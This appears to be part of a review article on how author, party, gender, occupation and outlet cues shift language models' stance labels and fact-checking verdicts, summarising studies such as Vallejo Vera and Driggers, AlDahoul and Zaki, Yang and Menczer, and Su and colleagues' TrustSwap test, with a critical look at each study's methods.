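The experiment also measures how much the models agree with a statement, not how they classify its stance. A stance classifier could keep labelling the Taiwan statement "for" while DeepSeek's own agreement dropped to zero. The ratings have no correct value because the statements are opinions. The results show that a source cue can greatly change a model's judgement, but they don't give an error rate for any stance or fact-checking system.

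Average agreement started at around 95%, so almost any disturbance to the prompt would lower it. This can't fully explain the drop, because the French and American labels disturbed the prompt just as much and lowered agreement less. But the drop may be a different size for ordinary text, which models agree with less to begin with. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) asked models to judge the writing quality of texts written by the paper's human author, with the label in the file name. Some bias remained, but it was weaker and had no clear direction.

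The University of Zurich's press release about the study, *AI evaluates texts without bias—until source is revealed* (2025), reported that models trust humans more than they trust other models. Compared with giving no source, naming a language model as the author lowered agreement by 0.85 points for Mistral, 0.53 for DeepSeek and 0.34 for Grok 2, and raised it by 0.6 for o3-mini. This smaller result got more attention than it deserved, because differences of this size would rarely affect a decision.

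### Party

*LLMs as annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2025) tested party labels on a task much closer to stance detection. It repeated, with language models, an experiment that *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts* (Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer, 2017) had run on people.

The original experiment used 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos. Ten coders marked each statement as positive or negative towards immigration and multiculturalism, or as neutral or unclear. The researchers had removed the real party names, then added a randomly chosen party name to some statements and left the rest without one. For example, "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" might become "We Greens stand for a modern and objective immigration policy". The other parties were the centre-left Social Democrats, the centre-right People's Party and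 the far-right Freedom Party.

The coders rated statements as more favourable to immigration when they were attributed to the Greens and less favourable when they were attributed to the Freedom Party. Naming either of the two mainstream parties made no detectable difference. Coders seemed to rely on the party's name mainly when the statement was ambiguous.

Vallejo Vera and Driggers gave the same statements and instructions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, all models from 2024 or earlier. Each model labelled all 200 statements in all five versions, ten times over, and its most common answer counted as its label. Compared with no party name, the average effects were:

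| Party named | Positive labels | Neutral labels | Negative labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | +13.9 points | −3.0 | −10.9 |
| Social Democrats | +6.7 points | −1.0 | −5.6 |
| Freedom Party | −15.9 points | −1.3 | +17.2 |

Naming the People's Party as the speaker also pushed labels towards "negative", but less strongly. The models therefore reacted to mainstream parties as well as to those at the extremes.

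Vallejo Vera and Driggers conclude that the models relied on party more heavily than people did, but some of their evidence is hard to interpret. When they compared labels for the same statement, the Freedom Party's coefficient was −0.75 for people and −2.93 for models. However, this type of statistical model measures an effect relative to the unexplained disagreement in the labels. If four models agree with one another more than ten people do, that alone moves the models' coefficients further from zero.

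The changes to neutral labels are clearer. Adding the Social Democrats' name moved 18% of GPT-4o's neutral labels to "positive" and none to "negative". The human coders' neutral labels moved in both directions about equally often, as they would if the party's name had no effect and the coders were just inconsistent.

Vallejo Vera and Driggers also added the same party names to 200 statements from Austrian parliamentary debates and press releases, mostly on less divisive topics where the parties have no well-known positions. Here, the labels did not depend on which party was named. An auditor who tests party names only on uncontroversial texts could therefore miss a large effect in texts about immigration.

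### Gender

When a model gives true-or-false verdicts, an auditor can also check whether information about the speaker makes it less accurate. *Unequal Verdicts* (Chalehchaleh, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2026) tested six models on 8,243 statements from LIAR, a dataset of short claims that PolitiFact has rated. It gave each speaker's job title in a neutral, a male and a female form, such as "judge", "male judge" and "female judge", and asked the models whether the statement was true or false. Five were open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and the sixth was GPT-4.1 mini, from April 2025.

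Switching between the male and female titles changed 6.5% to 23.6% of verdicts (the flip rate), depending on the model. Those figures probably overstate the effect of gender, because models can also change their verdicts at random. Chalehchaleh and colleagues ran each prompt five times at the models' default settings but didn't report how often the same prompt produced different verdicts, so there is no baseline for random variation. Llama 3.2 3B, the least stable model, had a flip rate of about 23% for every pair of titles. A model that gave its less usual answer to each statement 14% of the time would have a flip rate of 24% even if gender had no effect.

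The direction of the changes suggests a much smaller bias. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B each labelled 2.3 percentage points more statements false when the speaker was male, and Llama 3.2 3B labelled 2.2 points more. Phi-4 and Qwen3 14B labelled 0.8 and 0.7 points more false when the speaker was female. GPT-4.1 mini showed no significant difference. These results give no reason to think that language models in general are biased against speakers of either gender.

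Some of the statements are also poorly suited to testing the effect of swapping the speaker's gender. One reads, "For the past year, I was censored and muzzled." GPT-4.1 mini called it false when it was attributed to a congressman and true when it was attributed to a congresswoman, but changing the speaker changes the claim, so the correct answer may also change. Another statement was attributed to a "former female president", which the United States has never had. A claim that Abraham Lincoln tried to arm the slaves is a better test, because the speaker's gender has no bearing on whether it is true. GPT-4.1 mini called it true when it came from a male judge and false when it came from a female judge.

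The wording of the titles may have mattered as well. For GPT-4.1 mini, the verdict under the neutral title was the only one to differ on 7.4% of statements, compared with 3.0% for the male title and 3.5% for the female one. Chalehchaleh and colleagues suggest that explicit mentions of gender triggered the model's safety training and made its answers more consistent. A simpler possibility is that "male judge" and "female judge" are both unusual phrases and resemble each other more than either resembles "judge".

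### Occupation

AlDahoul and Zaki dealt with most of these problems in their October 2026 study of whether models judge claims less credible when they come from people with lower-status jobs. They also used PolitiFact claims, but left out those in the first person and those reporting what somebody said. They placed an invented account profile above each claim. Some profiles were cards with entries such as "Occupation: Service worker", and others were a more natural line of biography, which might mention a line cook in Columbus with a degree from Ohio State. The study randomly varied age, gender, origin, education, follower numbers and past fact-checks, along with irrelevant details such as a favourite season.

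Instead of counting verdicts, they read the probabilities that the model gave to the two possible answers:

p = P(False) / (P(True) + P(False))

The job gap is the difference in p between lower-status posters (service workers and manual labourers) and higher-status posters (accountants, executives and physicians) making the same claim. A positive gap means lower-status posters are doubted more. The gap is measured on the probit scale, where 0.01 is about 0.4 percentage points for a claim on which the model is evenly split.

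In a comparison of base models with their post-trained versions across six model families, using 1,792 claims, the gap rose by more than the noise floor only in Tülu 3 70B (by 0.021) and OLMo 2 32B (by 0.023). Both rises are under one percentage point. Both models were post-trained with the Tülu 3 recipe, whose data and intermediate versions are public. Post-training by Meta, Alibaba and Mistral did not detectably increase the gap, and Google's Gemma 3 27B failed a positive control.

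The best evidence that the recipe is responsible comes from comparing Tülu 3 70B with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which started from the same Meta base model. Meta's own post-training changed the gap by −0.002. It is less certain that *only* this recipe has the effect, because the gap in another usable family rose by about half as much, though that rise was within its margin of error. The format of the profile also mattered. When the card replaced the biography, the rise shrank to 0.001 in OLMo 2 but grew to 0.032 in Tülu 3.

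#### How the effect reversed

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. AlDahoul and Zaki then recorded these numbers in OLMo 2 32B just before it answered, using pairs of posters who were identical except that one had a lower-status job. They averaged the difference between the lower-status and higher-status versions to get a "status direction". Adding this direction to the numbers for another poster has roughly the same effect as giving that poster a lower-status job.

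In the base model, adding the status direction moved answers towards "true". The first stage of post-training is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example conversations. After this stage, adding the same direction moved answers towards "false". Later training on preferred and rejected answers strengthened this new effect.

The poster's job could be recovered from the model's activations with nearly 100% accuracy at every stage, so training changed how the job affected the answer rather than how strongly the model represented it. AlDahoul and Zaki also calculated a direction that separates false claims from true ones. In the base model, the status direction pointed partly away from "false", with a cosine of −0.24 (−1 would mean exactly opposite and 0 unrelated). After fine-tuning, it no longer did.

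They found this pattern in an exploratory run on 400 claims, which narrowly failed the test they had set for it in advance. They therefore wrote down new predictions and repeated the experiment on 400 different claims. On these claims, all the predictions held, and the job gap went from −0.009 in the base model to +0.014 in the final one.

Training had little effect on how verdicts differed by poster status. At every stage, about 2% of paired posters received different verdicts. In the base model, these differences favoured lower-status posters by a net 0.9 percentage points, and after training they were almost evenly balanced. Training mainly removed this small advantage, and the slight bias against lower-status posters that replaced it appears only in the model's probabilities.

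Nobody knows which training examples caused this. AlDahoul and Zaki searched all 866,138 fine-tuning conversations and found lower-status jobs in 0.4% of users' messages and professional jobs in 3.1%. No single source of conversations paired lower-status jobs with sceptical replies. Retraining the model without particular sources would be a more decisive test, but they haven't done that.

#### Commercial models

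On 10 October 2026, AlDahoul and Zaki ran a similar test with 800 claims on seven commercial models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-4o, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. They asked every model except GPT-4o for a rating from 0 (certainly true) to 100 (certainly false), because the services for those six models don't reveal the probabilities behind an answer.

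None of the seven models gave more suspicious ratings when the poster had lower status. Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings were slightly lower, and so more lenient, by 0.62 points out of 100, and this was the only gap that remained significant after correction for testing seven models. As a positive control, the researchers told the models that fact-checkers had rated two of the poster's earlier posts false. This raised the ratings by 1.3 to 7.0 points and also raised GPT-4o's probability of answering "False". The lack of a penalty for lower status therefore doesn't mean that the models ignored the account.

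The ratings support that conclusion better than the one-word verdicts do. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash hardly changed their verdicts even when the poster had a record of false posts, so testing only their verdicts could have missed a real effect of the poster's job. The ratings still can't rule out a very small effect. Gemini's 95% interval, from −0.44 to +0.60 points, excludes a gap of one point but not of half a point.

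#### Findings that did not hold up

Further testing overturned some results that AlDahoul and Zaki had obtained earlier in the project. One came from scaling up the base model's job gap before comparing it with the final model's. This adjustment seemed sensible because post-training makes models better at separating true claims from false ones, so all their reactions get stronger.

Suppose, for illustration, that the gap is −0.04 both before and after training, while discernment grows by a factor of 2.5. The adjusted calculation gives −0.04 − (2.5 × −0.04) = +0.06, which looks like new suspicion of lower-status posters even though the gap has not changed. In the real case, a model with 7 billion parameters had an adjusted effect of 0.069, but the plain difference was only 0.011, and it was −0.007 on new claims. AlDahoul and Zaki now recommend reporting the plain difference first.

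Training also changes a model's response to almost everything in a profile. The effect of an emoji showing the poster's favourite colour changed by up to 0.029, more than the job effect in either of the two affected models. The noise floor therefore has to account for changes that training itself causes.

The third fault was that some models couldn't do the task but still produced plausible numbers. After training, Olmo 3.1 32B assigned at most 3% of its probability to the words "True" and "False", so p described a tiny and perhaps unrepresentative part of its output. OLMo 2 13B gave proper answers but failed the control with earlier false posts. The job gaps alone would not have revealed either failure.

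### When is the speaker evidence?

A fact-checker who knows that someone has posted many false claims has a reason to be more careful with the next one. Probability theory shows how much that record should count:

odds that the claim is false = odds for this speaker's claims in general × [P(evidence | claim false) / P(evidence | claim true)]

Suppose that 60% of one poster's claims are false and 30% of another's. If both post the same claim and there is no other evidence, the claim is 60% likely to be false when it comes from the first poster and 30% when it comes from the second. Then a document turns up that is 50 times as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false. The chance that the claim is false drops to about 3% for the first poster and 1% for the second, so both should get the verdict "true". The speaker should matter most when evidence is thin and hardly at all when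 it is strong. A model that reverses a well-supported verdict because of the poster's record gives the record too much weight. Reliability labels on evidence raise a similar problem.

Real records are less reliable than this example assumes. *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (2017), which introduced the LIAR dataset, gives each speaker a "credit history" that counts how many of their statements received each of PolitiFact's lower ratings. The American politician Mitt Romney's history lists 19 statements rated Pants on Fire and 32 rated false. The counts include the statement being tested, so a classifier can get part of the answer from the history unless the researcher subtracts that statement.

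Speaker histories raise classifiers' scores. According to *A Survey on Natural Language Processing for Fake News Detection* (2018), using a larger record of speakers' credibility improved one early system's accuracy on LIAR by 21%. But *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (2023) leaves these histories out because PolitiFact doesn't choose statements at random. A politician who says many true but dull things and a few outrageous false ones may have a terrible PolitiFact record. A classifier that learns to rely on that record will do well on other PolitiFact statements and worse on everything else the politician says. Histories also can't help with new and obscure accounts, which have no record.

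A person's job, nationality or gender is a weaker reason to doubt them than their own history. None of the experiments above shows that line cooks post more falsehoods than accountants. Even if cooks did so on average, marking down an honest cook for what other cooks post would be unfair, and a gain in accuracy wouldn't settle whether it was acceptable. AlDahoul and Zaki connect this to testimonial injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wronging people by giving their word less credit because of prejudice about who they are.

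Some claims, such as "I voted against the bill," can't be judged without knowing who made them. For claims that a named person said something, Pavlíček and colleagues prompted the model to check the speaker, the words and the date separately, since similar words from somebody else don't support the claim. Changing the speaker's name in such cases can legitimately change the verdict.

In stance detection, knowing who is speaking can help show what a text means. Vallejo Vera and Driggers give the example "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants", which could promise help or threaten deportation. Knowing the speaker's party makes one reading more likely. Their experiment assigned parties at random, so it couldn't show any benefit from using this information. With the real parties attached, a model that relied on them might have labeled more texts correctly.

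Whether that habit is acceptable depends on what the labels are for. A moderator who wants the most likely meaning of one post may be right to consider the author. A political scientist who wants to know whether the Greens have become more sceptical of immigration shouldn't use a classifier that treats Green authorship as evidence of support for it, because the shift would show up in statements that don't fit the party's reputation. The classifier would tend to label ambiguous statements "positive", which would hide the change.

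### Hiding the author

The simplest remedy is to remove the author's name and other details before the model reads the text, which is the first recommendation in the University of Zurich press release. Removing them works better than asking the model to be fair. When Vallejo Vera and Driggers told their models not to consider the party, it still affected the labels, and the lean towards "positive" for the Greens and Social Democrats grew a little. *Prestige over merit* (2025), an audit of models as reviewers of academic papers, cites other work in which instructions to be fair often reduced bias only superficially.

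Removing the author also removes useful information. In *Exploiting contextual information to improve stance detection in informal political discourse*, Sucu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025 to label posts from an American political forum as left or right. The models first saw each post alone, then with a profile summarising the author's other posts. The profile raised accuracy by between 17.5 and 38.5 percentage points. Grok 2 gained the most, rising from 35.5% to 74%.

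Those gains exaggerate how much accuracy a stance classifier would lose without the author's profile. The correct answer was the author's declared political affiliation, not the position in the post, and each profile revealed part of that answer by including a guess at the author's political leaning. Without the profile, every model scored below 45% on a two-way choice, where guessing would get about half right. Many of the answers may have been neither "left" nor "right", in which case the profile helped partly by making the models more likely to pick one. A fairer estimate would need posts that people had labelled for stance, with and without the author in view.

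Deleting a name doesn't always hide who is speaking. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), Qwen2.5-72B, a model from 2024, identified the true author of anonymised scientific papers 42% of the time, compared with 11% for people. Identifying the author of a short post should be harder, because it contains far fewer clues than a paper and most posters aren't well known. But in an audit of bias by job or nationality, the model only has to infer the author's group, and dialect or a mention of the night shift may be enough. Removing such clues could also change the post's stance.

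For most stance labelling, it makes sense to hide the author's name and reveal it only when the text is too ambiguous to label without it. The University of Zurich also suggests asking the same question with and without the source and treating a changed answer as a warning. Each version needs several runs, because with a model as unstable as Llama 3.2 3B, a single pair of runs could flag nearly a quarter of the texts, most of them perhaps by chance. When the answer does depend on the author, the comparison can't show which answer is right, so a person still has to read the text.

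## Does it matter which outlet is named?

An outlet's name is usually better evidence than a stranger's job or nationality, because outlets have long track records and rating services publish scores for them. A model whose judgment changes with the name therefore isn't necessarily wrong. Researchers can also compare a model's ratings of outlets with those scores, whereas AlDahoul and Zaki had no outside standard for their invented posters.

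### How models rate outlets

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, tested six models from 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 4 Maverick. They downloaded the homepages of English-language news sites that NewsGuard had rated, gave each model the text and asked whether the outlet was reliable or unreliable. The prompt didn't define either word. All six models gave usable answers for 2,286 outlets, of which NewsGuard rated 1,188 reliable and 1,098 unreliable.

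The models correctly labeled 85% to 97% of the unreliable outlets, but some did much worse on the reliable ones. GPT-4o mini labeled 32% of the reliable outlets as unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick 35%.

Among outlets that NewsGuard rated reliable, the models consistently labeled right-leaning ones unreliable more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. This is an equal opportunity gap, with NewsGuard's ratings treated as the correct answers. To stop large groups from dominating the result, Loru and colleagues repeatedly drew 40 outlets from each combination of political leaning and NewsGuard rating. They suspect that extremist rhetoric and misinformation often appear together in the training text, so the models learned to label ordinary right-leaning journalism unreliable when it uses similar words.

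Models seem to base much of their judgement of an outlet on what they learned about it in training. Given only the web address, Gemini still had an F1 score of 0.78, compared with 0.86 when it was also given the homepage. GPT-4o mini's scores were 0.77 and 0.79.

The political gap could arise without political bias if a model sets a higher bar for reliability than the rating service does. Suppose that the service passes outlets that score at least 60 out of 100, while a model in effect requires 75. If the left-leaning outlets that pass mostly score 90 and the right-leaning ones mostly score 70, the model will reject most of the right-leaning ones even if it would give every outlet the same score as the service. Some models do seem to set a higher bar. Loru and colleagues also compared the models' answers with the credibility ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) for 916 outlets. The answers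 mostly matched the ratings for outlets of high and low credibility, but GPT-4o mini called 75% of the medium ones unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick 77%. A better test for political bias would compare left- and right-leaning outlets with the same NewsGuard score.

*Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) comes closer to that test because it uses numerical ratings. Its current version covers nine OpenAI, Google and Meta models from 2024. Each model saw only a site's web address and rated its credibility from 0 to 1, or answered −1 if it didn't know the site. The expert score for each site combined six sets of ratings, including NewsGuard's and MBFC's. Yang and Menczer measured each site's political leaning by which party's voters shared its links on Twitter, using data from an earlier team that had matched over half a million accounts with US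 voter records.

Yang and Menczer subtracted the expert score from each model's score for 2,683 sites, then compared the differences for left-leaning and right-leaning sites. Seven of the nine models favoured left-leaning sites. GPT-4 and o1-mini showed no significant lean, although the abstract attributes a lean to all nine. For most models the paper gives only a t-statistic, which shows how clear a difference is but not how big. With this many sites, even a small difference can be very clear.

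Noise would normally have made the models look too harsh on left-leaning sites, the opposite of this result. The models' ratings correlated with the experts' at only 0.50 on average, and ratings with such a weak correlation tend to be too low for sites that experts score highly and too high for sites that they score poorly. Left-leaning sites had the higher expert scores.

The nine models' ratings are not nine independent pieces of evidence, though. The ratings correlated with one another at 0.79, probably because the models learned from much of the same text, and the models sometimes made the same mistakes. Five of them mistook aldf.com, the site of the American Lyme Disease Foundation, for the site of the Animal Legal Defense Fund.

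The lean was also easy to change. All nine models favoured right-leaning sites when Yang and Menczer told them to identify as Republicans. When told to identify as Independents, five models showed no significant lean, and the other four leaned left, but less than they did as Democrats. The ratings they gave as Independents were also the closest to the experts'.

### What if the rating services lean?

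All these gaps depend on the rating services, which some critics think lean left. If they do, their ratings would hide part of any left lean in a model. Suppose a service scores right-leaning outlets five points too low and a model scores them another five points lower. The measured gap is five points, but the true gap is ten. The ratings would create a false left lean only if the services scored right-leaning outlets too high or left-leaning outlets too low.

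As with PolitiFact, the greater risk is that a model shares a standard's slant and so looks neutral. MBFC's credibility rating raises some concern here. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same study, reports that the rating takes account of political bias and a site's traffic and longevity as well as its accuracy. A partisan outlet could therefore be rated less credible even if its facts are right.

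The rating services largely agree with one another, which counts in their favour. Yang and Menczer report high consistency among the six sets of ratings they used. But raters who share an outlook would also agree, so it helps to ask people with different politics.

Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, did this for 27 American and 20 German outlets. They collected ratings from three open models, the newest of which was OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B from August 2025. They then compared the answers with MBFC's ratings of factual reporting and with opinion surveys that give separate results for each political camp. For the American outlets, the rank correlations on credibility were:

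| Ratings by | MBFC | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.81 | 0.36 | −0.05 | −0.24 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| MBFC | – | 0.72 | 0.77 | −0.47 |

The bottom row is the most useful for judging MBFC. Independents agreed with its ratings slightly more than Democrats did, which suggests that MBFC isn't simply reproducing one party's taste. Republicans tended to trust the outlets that MBFC rates lower (−0.47), but this can't settle who is right, because either correct or slanted ratings could produce that result.

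The other rows are harder to interpret. With 27 outlets, chance could easily produce Llama's −0.24 for Republicans, though the paper marks it as significant. The low correlations with Independents also look odd beside the high ones with MBFC. If GPT-OSS had used a single set of ratings for both comparisons, matching MBFC as well as it did would require a correlation with Independents of about 0.24 or more. The models probably rated each outlet separately for each comparison, on MBFC's scale for factual reporting and on the survey's scale for trustworthiness, and their answers seem to have depended a good deal on which quality they were asked about.

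The camps disagreed much less about where outlets stand politically. Even Republicans' views of outlets' politics correlated with MBFC's at 0.75, so the dispute is mainly about trust. In Germany, people's attitudes to the media as a whole mattered at least as much as whether they were on the left or the right. MBFC's ratings correlated at 0.86 with those of people who generally agree with mainstream media and at −0.08 with those of people who reject it. The correlations were 0.83 for the liberal left and 0.40 for the conservative right.

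Wenzel Neves and colleagues also asked every question in both English and German, and the language made little difference to accuracy. The only significant change was in GPT-OSS, whose ratings of factual reporting were slightly more accurate in English. It also gave valid answers to more of the prompts in English (93.6%) than in German (89.0%).

The models may agree closely with MBFC partly because they memorized its ratings. GPT-OSS mentioned MBFC or AllSides, another rating site, in 1.8% of its explanations, although the prompts mentioned neither. If a model has learned MBFC's ratings, its agreement with them is not evidence that they are right.

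Two other studies used human raters, and both are weak evidence. Loru and colleagues asked 50 Italian adults to judge Italian outlets after reading the homepage and up to two articles. Among the 27 outlets that an automated system built on Gemini 2.0 Flash could also rate, participants trusted those NewsGuard rates unreliable about as often as those it rates reliable. The system flagged every unreliable outlet, but it also flagged 77% of the outlets that participants trusted. Participants paid more attention to tone and writing style and rarely considered who owned the site, which NewsGuard checks, so these results don't discredit NewsGuard.

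Prama and Islam (2025), in *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh*, compared nine models with 32 people from journalism and media studies, some of them students. The average correlation was 0.45, close to the American figure. They also report that six models favoured outlets aligned with one party, the Awami League. But their human raters classed only one of the 20 outlets as aligned with that party, so there is very little evidence for this finding.

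The best support for the services comes from an experiment by Pennycook and Rand, which Yang and Menczer cite. People's ratings of news sources followed their politics, but the combined ratings of both sides correlated strongly with the experts'. On this evidence, the services are good enough to separate strong outlets from poor ones, but much less useful for deciding whether a modest gap between left and right is deserved.

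### Reliability labels on evidence

Some fact-checking systems turn these ratings into labels on the evidence, so a disputed score for an outlet can affect the verdict on a claim. Su and colleagues, whose facebook.com example appeared earlier, measured how often this happens with a test they call TrustSwap:

1. The model receives a claim and several pieces of evidence. Each piece has a text, a web domain and a trust label: high, medium, low or unknown.
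2. The model answers "supported", "refuted" or "not enough evidence". It also states its confidence from 0 to 1 and says whether it needs to search for more.
3. The researchers exchange the high and low labels, leave every text and domain name alone, and ask again.
4. They count how often the verdict changes, using only pairs in which the model was at least 70% confident in one of its two answers.

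The labels came from a hand-made list of about 150 domains, MBFC's ratings and simple rules, such as trusting government sites. Social media counted as low-trust regardless of who posted.

Su and colleagues tested two small 2025 models from Alibaba, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which have 4 and 8 billion parameters. They tested each one before and after reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and receives a reward for good ones. They also tested Veri-R1, a 3-billion-parameter fact-checking model that another team had trained in a similar way. The main results use 984 AVeriTeC claims and a prompt that gives no advice about the labels:

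| Model | Flip rate | Reversals | Changes to or from "not enough evidence" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.6% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, after training | 8.9% | 1.9% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.5% | 4.2% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 15.0% | 2.6% | 12.5% |
| Veri-R1 | 20.3% | 2.6% | 17.7% |

One row doesn't add up exactly because of rounding. Across three datasets and two prompts, the Qwen3 models had flip rates between 3.8% and 22.6%, while Veri-R1's lay between 15.8% and 50.0%. Veri-R1 was tested with an unfamiliar prompt format, so its flip rates may be higher than they would be in normal use.

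In 49 of 50 comparisons, worse labels lowered the models' confidence and increased their requests for more evidence, and better labels had the opposite effect. This is a good positive control because it clearly shows that the models distinguished better labels from worse ones.

Most of the changed verdicts fit the same pattern. When the trained 4B model changed a verdict to or from "not enough evidence", 73% of the changes were to that answer, and 95% of those happened where the swap lowered trust. Random instability would not produce such one-sided changes.

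The reversals, from "supported" to "refuted" or back, are less clear. For the same model, 74% of them happened in sets of evidence with high labels and no low ones. Such sets also made up 74% of those that the swap altered, so reversals were no more common there than elsewhere. Some of them might have happened after any small edit to the prompt. The models always chose their most likely answer, so rerunning the same prompt shouldn't change the result. But the study didn't measure how often answers change after an edit that keeps the meaning, such as replacing "high" with a synonym.

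#### Training can make it worse

Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's flip rate in every combination of dataset and prompt. The reward was based on the format, the verdict and the choice of evidence to cite, not on trust labels. However, every training claim with a low-trust source had "refuted" as its correct answer, so the model could have learned to use the label as a hint.

On AVeriTeC, training reduced reversals from 4.2% to 2.6%, while changes involving "not enough evidence" doubled. Reversals should have increased if the model had simply learned that "low" means "refuted". The trained model also answered "not enough evidence" more often overall, for 26% of claims instead of 16%, and its accuracy fell from 67.0% to 65.1%. Part of the higher flip rate may therefore come from the model abstaining more readily. Training had small and mixed effects on the 4B model.

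#### Attempts to fix it

In a second prompt, Su and colleagues told the models that the label is not a sign of truth and must not flip the verdict. With this prompt, the flip rate rose in 14 of 15 comparisons. For the trained 4B model, it rose from 8.9% to 20.0%, and 18.6 of those 20 percentage points were changes involving "not enough evidence".

That prompt was a poor test of the rule, because it also advised the models to ask for another search instead of committing to an answer when only low-trust sources were available. The models seem to have followed this advice. The advice doesn't cover reversals, which fell slightly for the 4B model, from 1.9% to 1.4%, but rose for Veri-R1, from 2.6% to 6.0%.

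Training on swapped pairs worked a little better. This method, called trust-swap augmentation, shows the model each training claim twice, once with the original labels and once with high and low swapped, with the same correct verdict both times. It lowered the 4B model's flip rate from 8.9% to 7.8%, with clear reductions in four of the six dataset-prompt combinations. Accuracy did not meaningfully drop, and the labels still affected confidence. The method also helped when the researchers replaced every label with "unknown", which the model had not seen in training.

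The improvement was still small. Reversals didn't fall at all, and the 29 claims whose verdicts flipped most persistently kept flipping. For the 8B model, the flip rate fell from 15.0% to 14.7%, a difference easily explained by chance. Su and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have learned less from the swapped pairs because they had to train it more gently to keep it stable, but they haven't tested this.

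### Should a label ever change the verdict?

These flip rates count every changed verdict as a mistake. Su and colleagues defend that rule by arguing that a label may be wrong, out of date or tampered with, and that a model can instead lower its confidence or request more evidence.

How much evidence a statement provides depends on its source. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and one outlet prints a statement supporting it. If the outlet is reliable and is 19 times as likely to print the statement when the claim is true as when it is false, the claim becomes 95% likely to be true. If the outlet is unreliable and is only 1.5 times as likely to do so, the probability is 60%. It is reasonable to label the claim "supported" in the first case and "not enough evidence" in the second, even though the text is identical.

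In one of the study's examples, the claim was that ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency, had removed thousands of gang members, and the evidence was two figures from ice.gov, 5,396 and 5,872. When the reliability label on both figures was changed from high to low, the trained 4B model switched from "supported" to "not enough evidence". A careful person who learned that the agency's figures were unreliable might do the same. Readers who see only the verdict don't benefit from the model's lower confidence.

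A weaker rule allows such abstentions and counts only reversals as errors, which lowers the rates in the main test to between 1.2% and 4.2%. Su and colleagues accept this rule for a system that passes doubtful claims to human fact-checkers. They prefer the strict rule when verdicts go straight to the public or someone could tamper with the labels.

Even a reversal can be reasonable when sources conflict. If a trusted outlet supports a claim and a distrusted one denies it, swapping their labels should shift a reader towards the denial. Su and colleagues argue that this can't justify reversals in high-trust sets, where the swap lowers every high label. However, those sets can also contain sources labelled medium or unknown, which may look more trustworthy than the others after the swap. The argument is therefore secure only when all the sources start with the same label.

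### Choosing between outlets

A chatbot that searches the web must choose which articles to use before judging a claim. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) studied this choice in twelve models from 2024 and early 2025. Most were small open models, but the set also included OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano.

They used 60 news outlets, 20 each from the left, centre and right. In a direct test, the model saw two outlet names and ranked them by journalistic standards. In an indirect test, it saw two short articles on the same event, each with an outlet's name attached, and picked the one that better met those standards. A language model had written the articles, and the researchers varied the names and the order. For each outlet they calculated

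preference percentage = comparisons won / all comparisons involving that outlet

If names didn't matter, every outlet would win about half the time in the indirect test. The standard deviation of the win percentages therefore measures how strongly names affect a model's choices. A perfectly consistent ranking of 60 outlets would give a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points.

| Model | Spread when ranking names | Spread when choosing articles |
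|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 29.0 | 18.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.4 | 19.0 |
| Mistral Nemo | 28.8 | 10.3 |
| DeepSeek's version of Llama 3.1 8B | 21.3 | 4.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.7 | 10.7 |

Outlet names influenced which articles the models chose, but usually less than the direct rankings would suggest. The agreement between a model's two rankings also varied widely from model to model. This limits what we can learn from the rating studies, because a model may score an outlet badly when asked and still use its articles. The two versions of Llama 3.1 8B share a base model, so the large difference between them must come from later training.

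Khan and colleagues then used real articles on 3,855 news events from AllSides, which collects a left-leaning, a centre and a right-leaning article on each event. The models had to choose one of the three. The researchers first hid the outlet names, then showed them, then swapped them between articles, which let them vary names and content separately.

Showing the outlets' names changed the models' choices substantially, and most of the larger models favoured outlets on the left and in the centre. When the names were swapped, the choices tended to follow them, and articles from right-leaning outlets did well under the name of a left-leaning or centrist one. Khan and colleagues describe the names as adding to a tilt against right-leaning articles, so content or style must also have played some part. Still, a study that shows models real articles with the outlets named could easily mistake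 a preference for certain outlets for a preference for left-wing views.

Telling the models to ignore preconceptions about news sources and judge only the article did little to reduce their preference for left-leaning and centrist articles, and sometimes increased it. Unlike the prompt in TrustSwap, this one contained no competing advice about sources, so its failure is better evidence that instructions alone don't work.

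Nobody has established where the preferences come from. Khan and colleagues searched ten large collections of training text for documents that mention both an outlet and the phrase "journalistic standards". The counts didn't match the models' rankings. Fox News ranked low even though it appeared more often than CNN and the BBC, which ranked high.

The preferences also depend on how a name is written. GPT-4.1 nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when it was given the full name, but in only 53% when it was given the account name, @apfactcheck. A model might therefore favour an impostor with a convincing name over the real organisation under its account name.

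## Do classifiers favour one political side?

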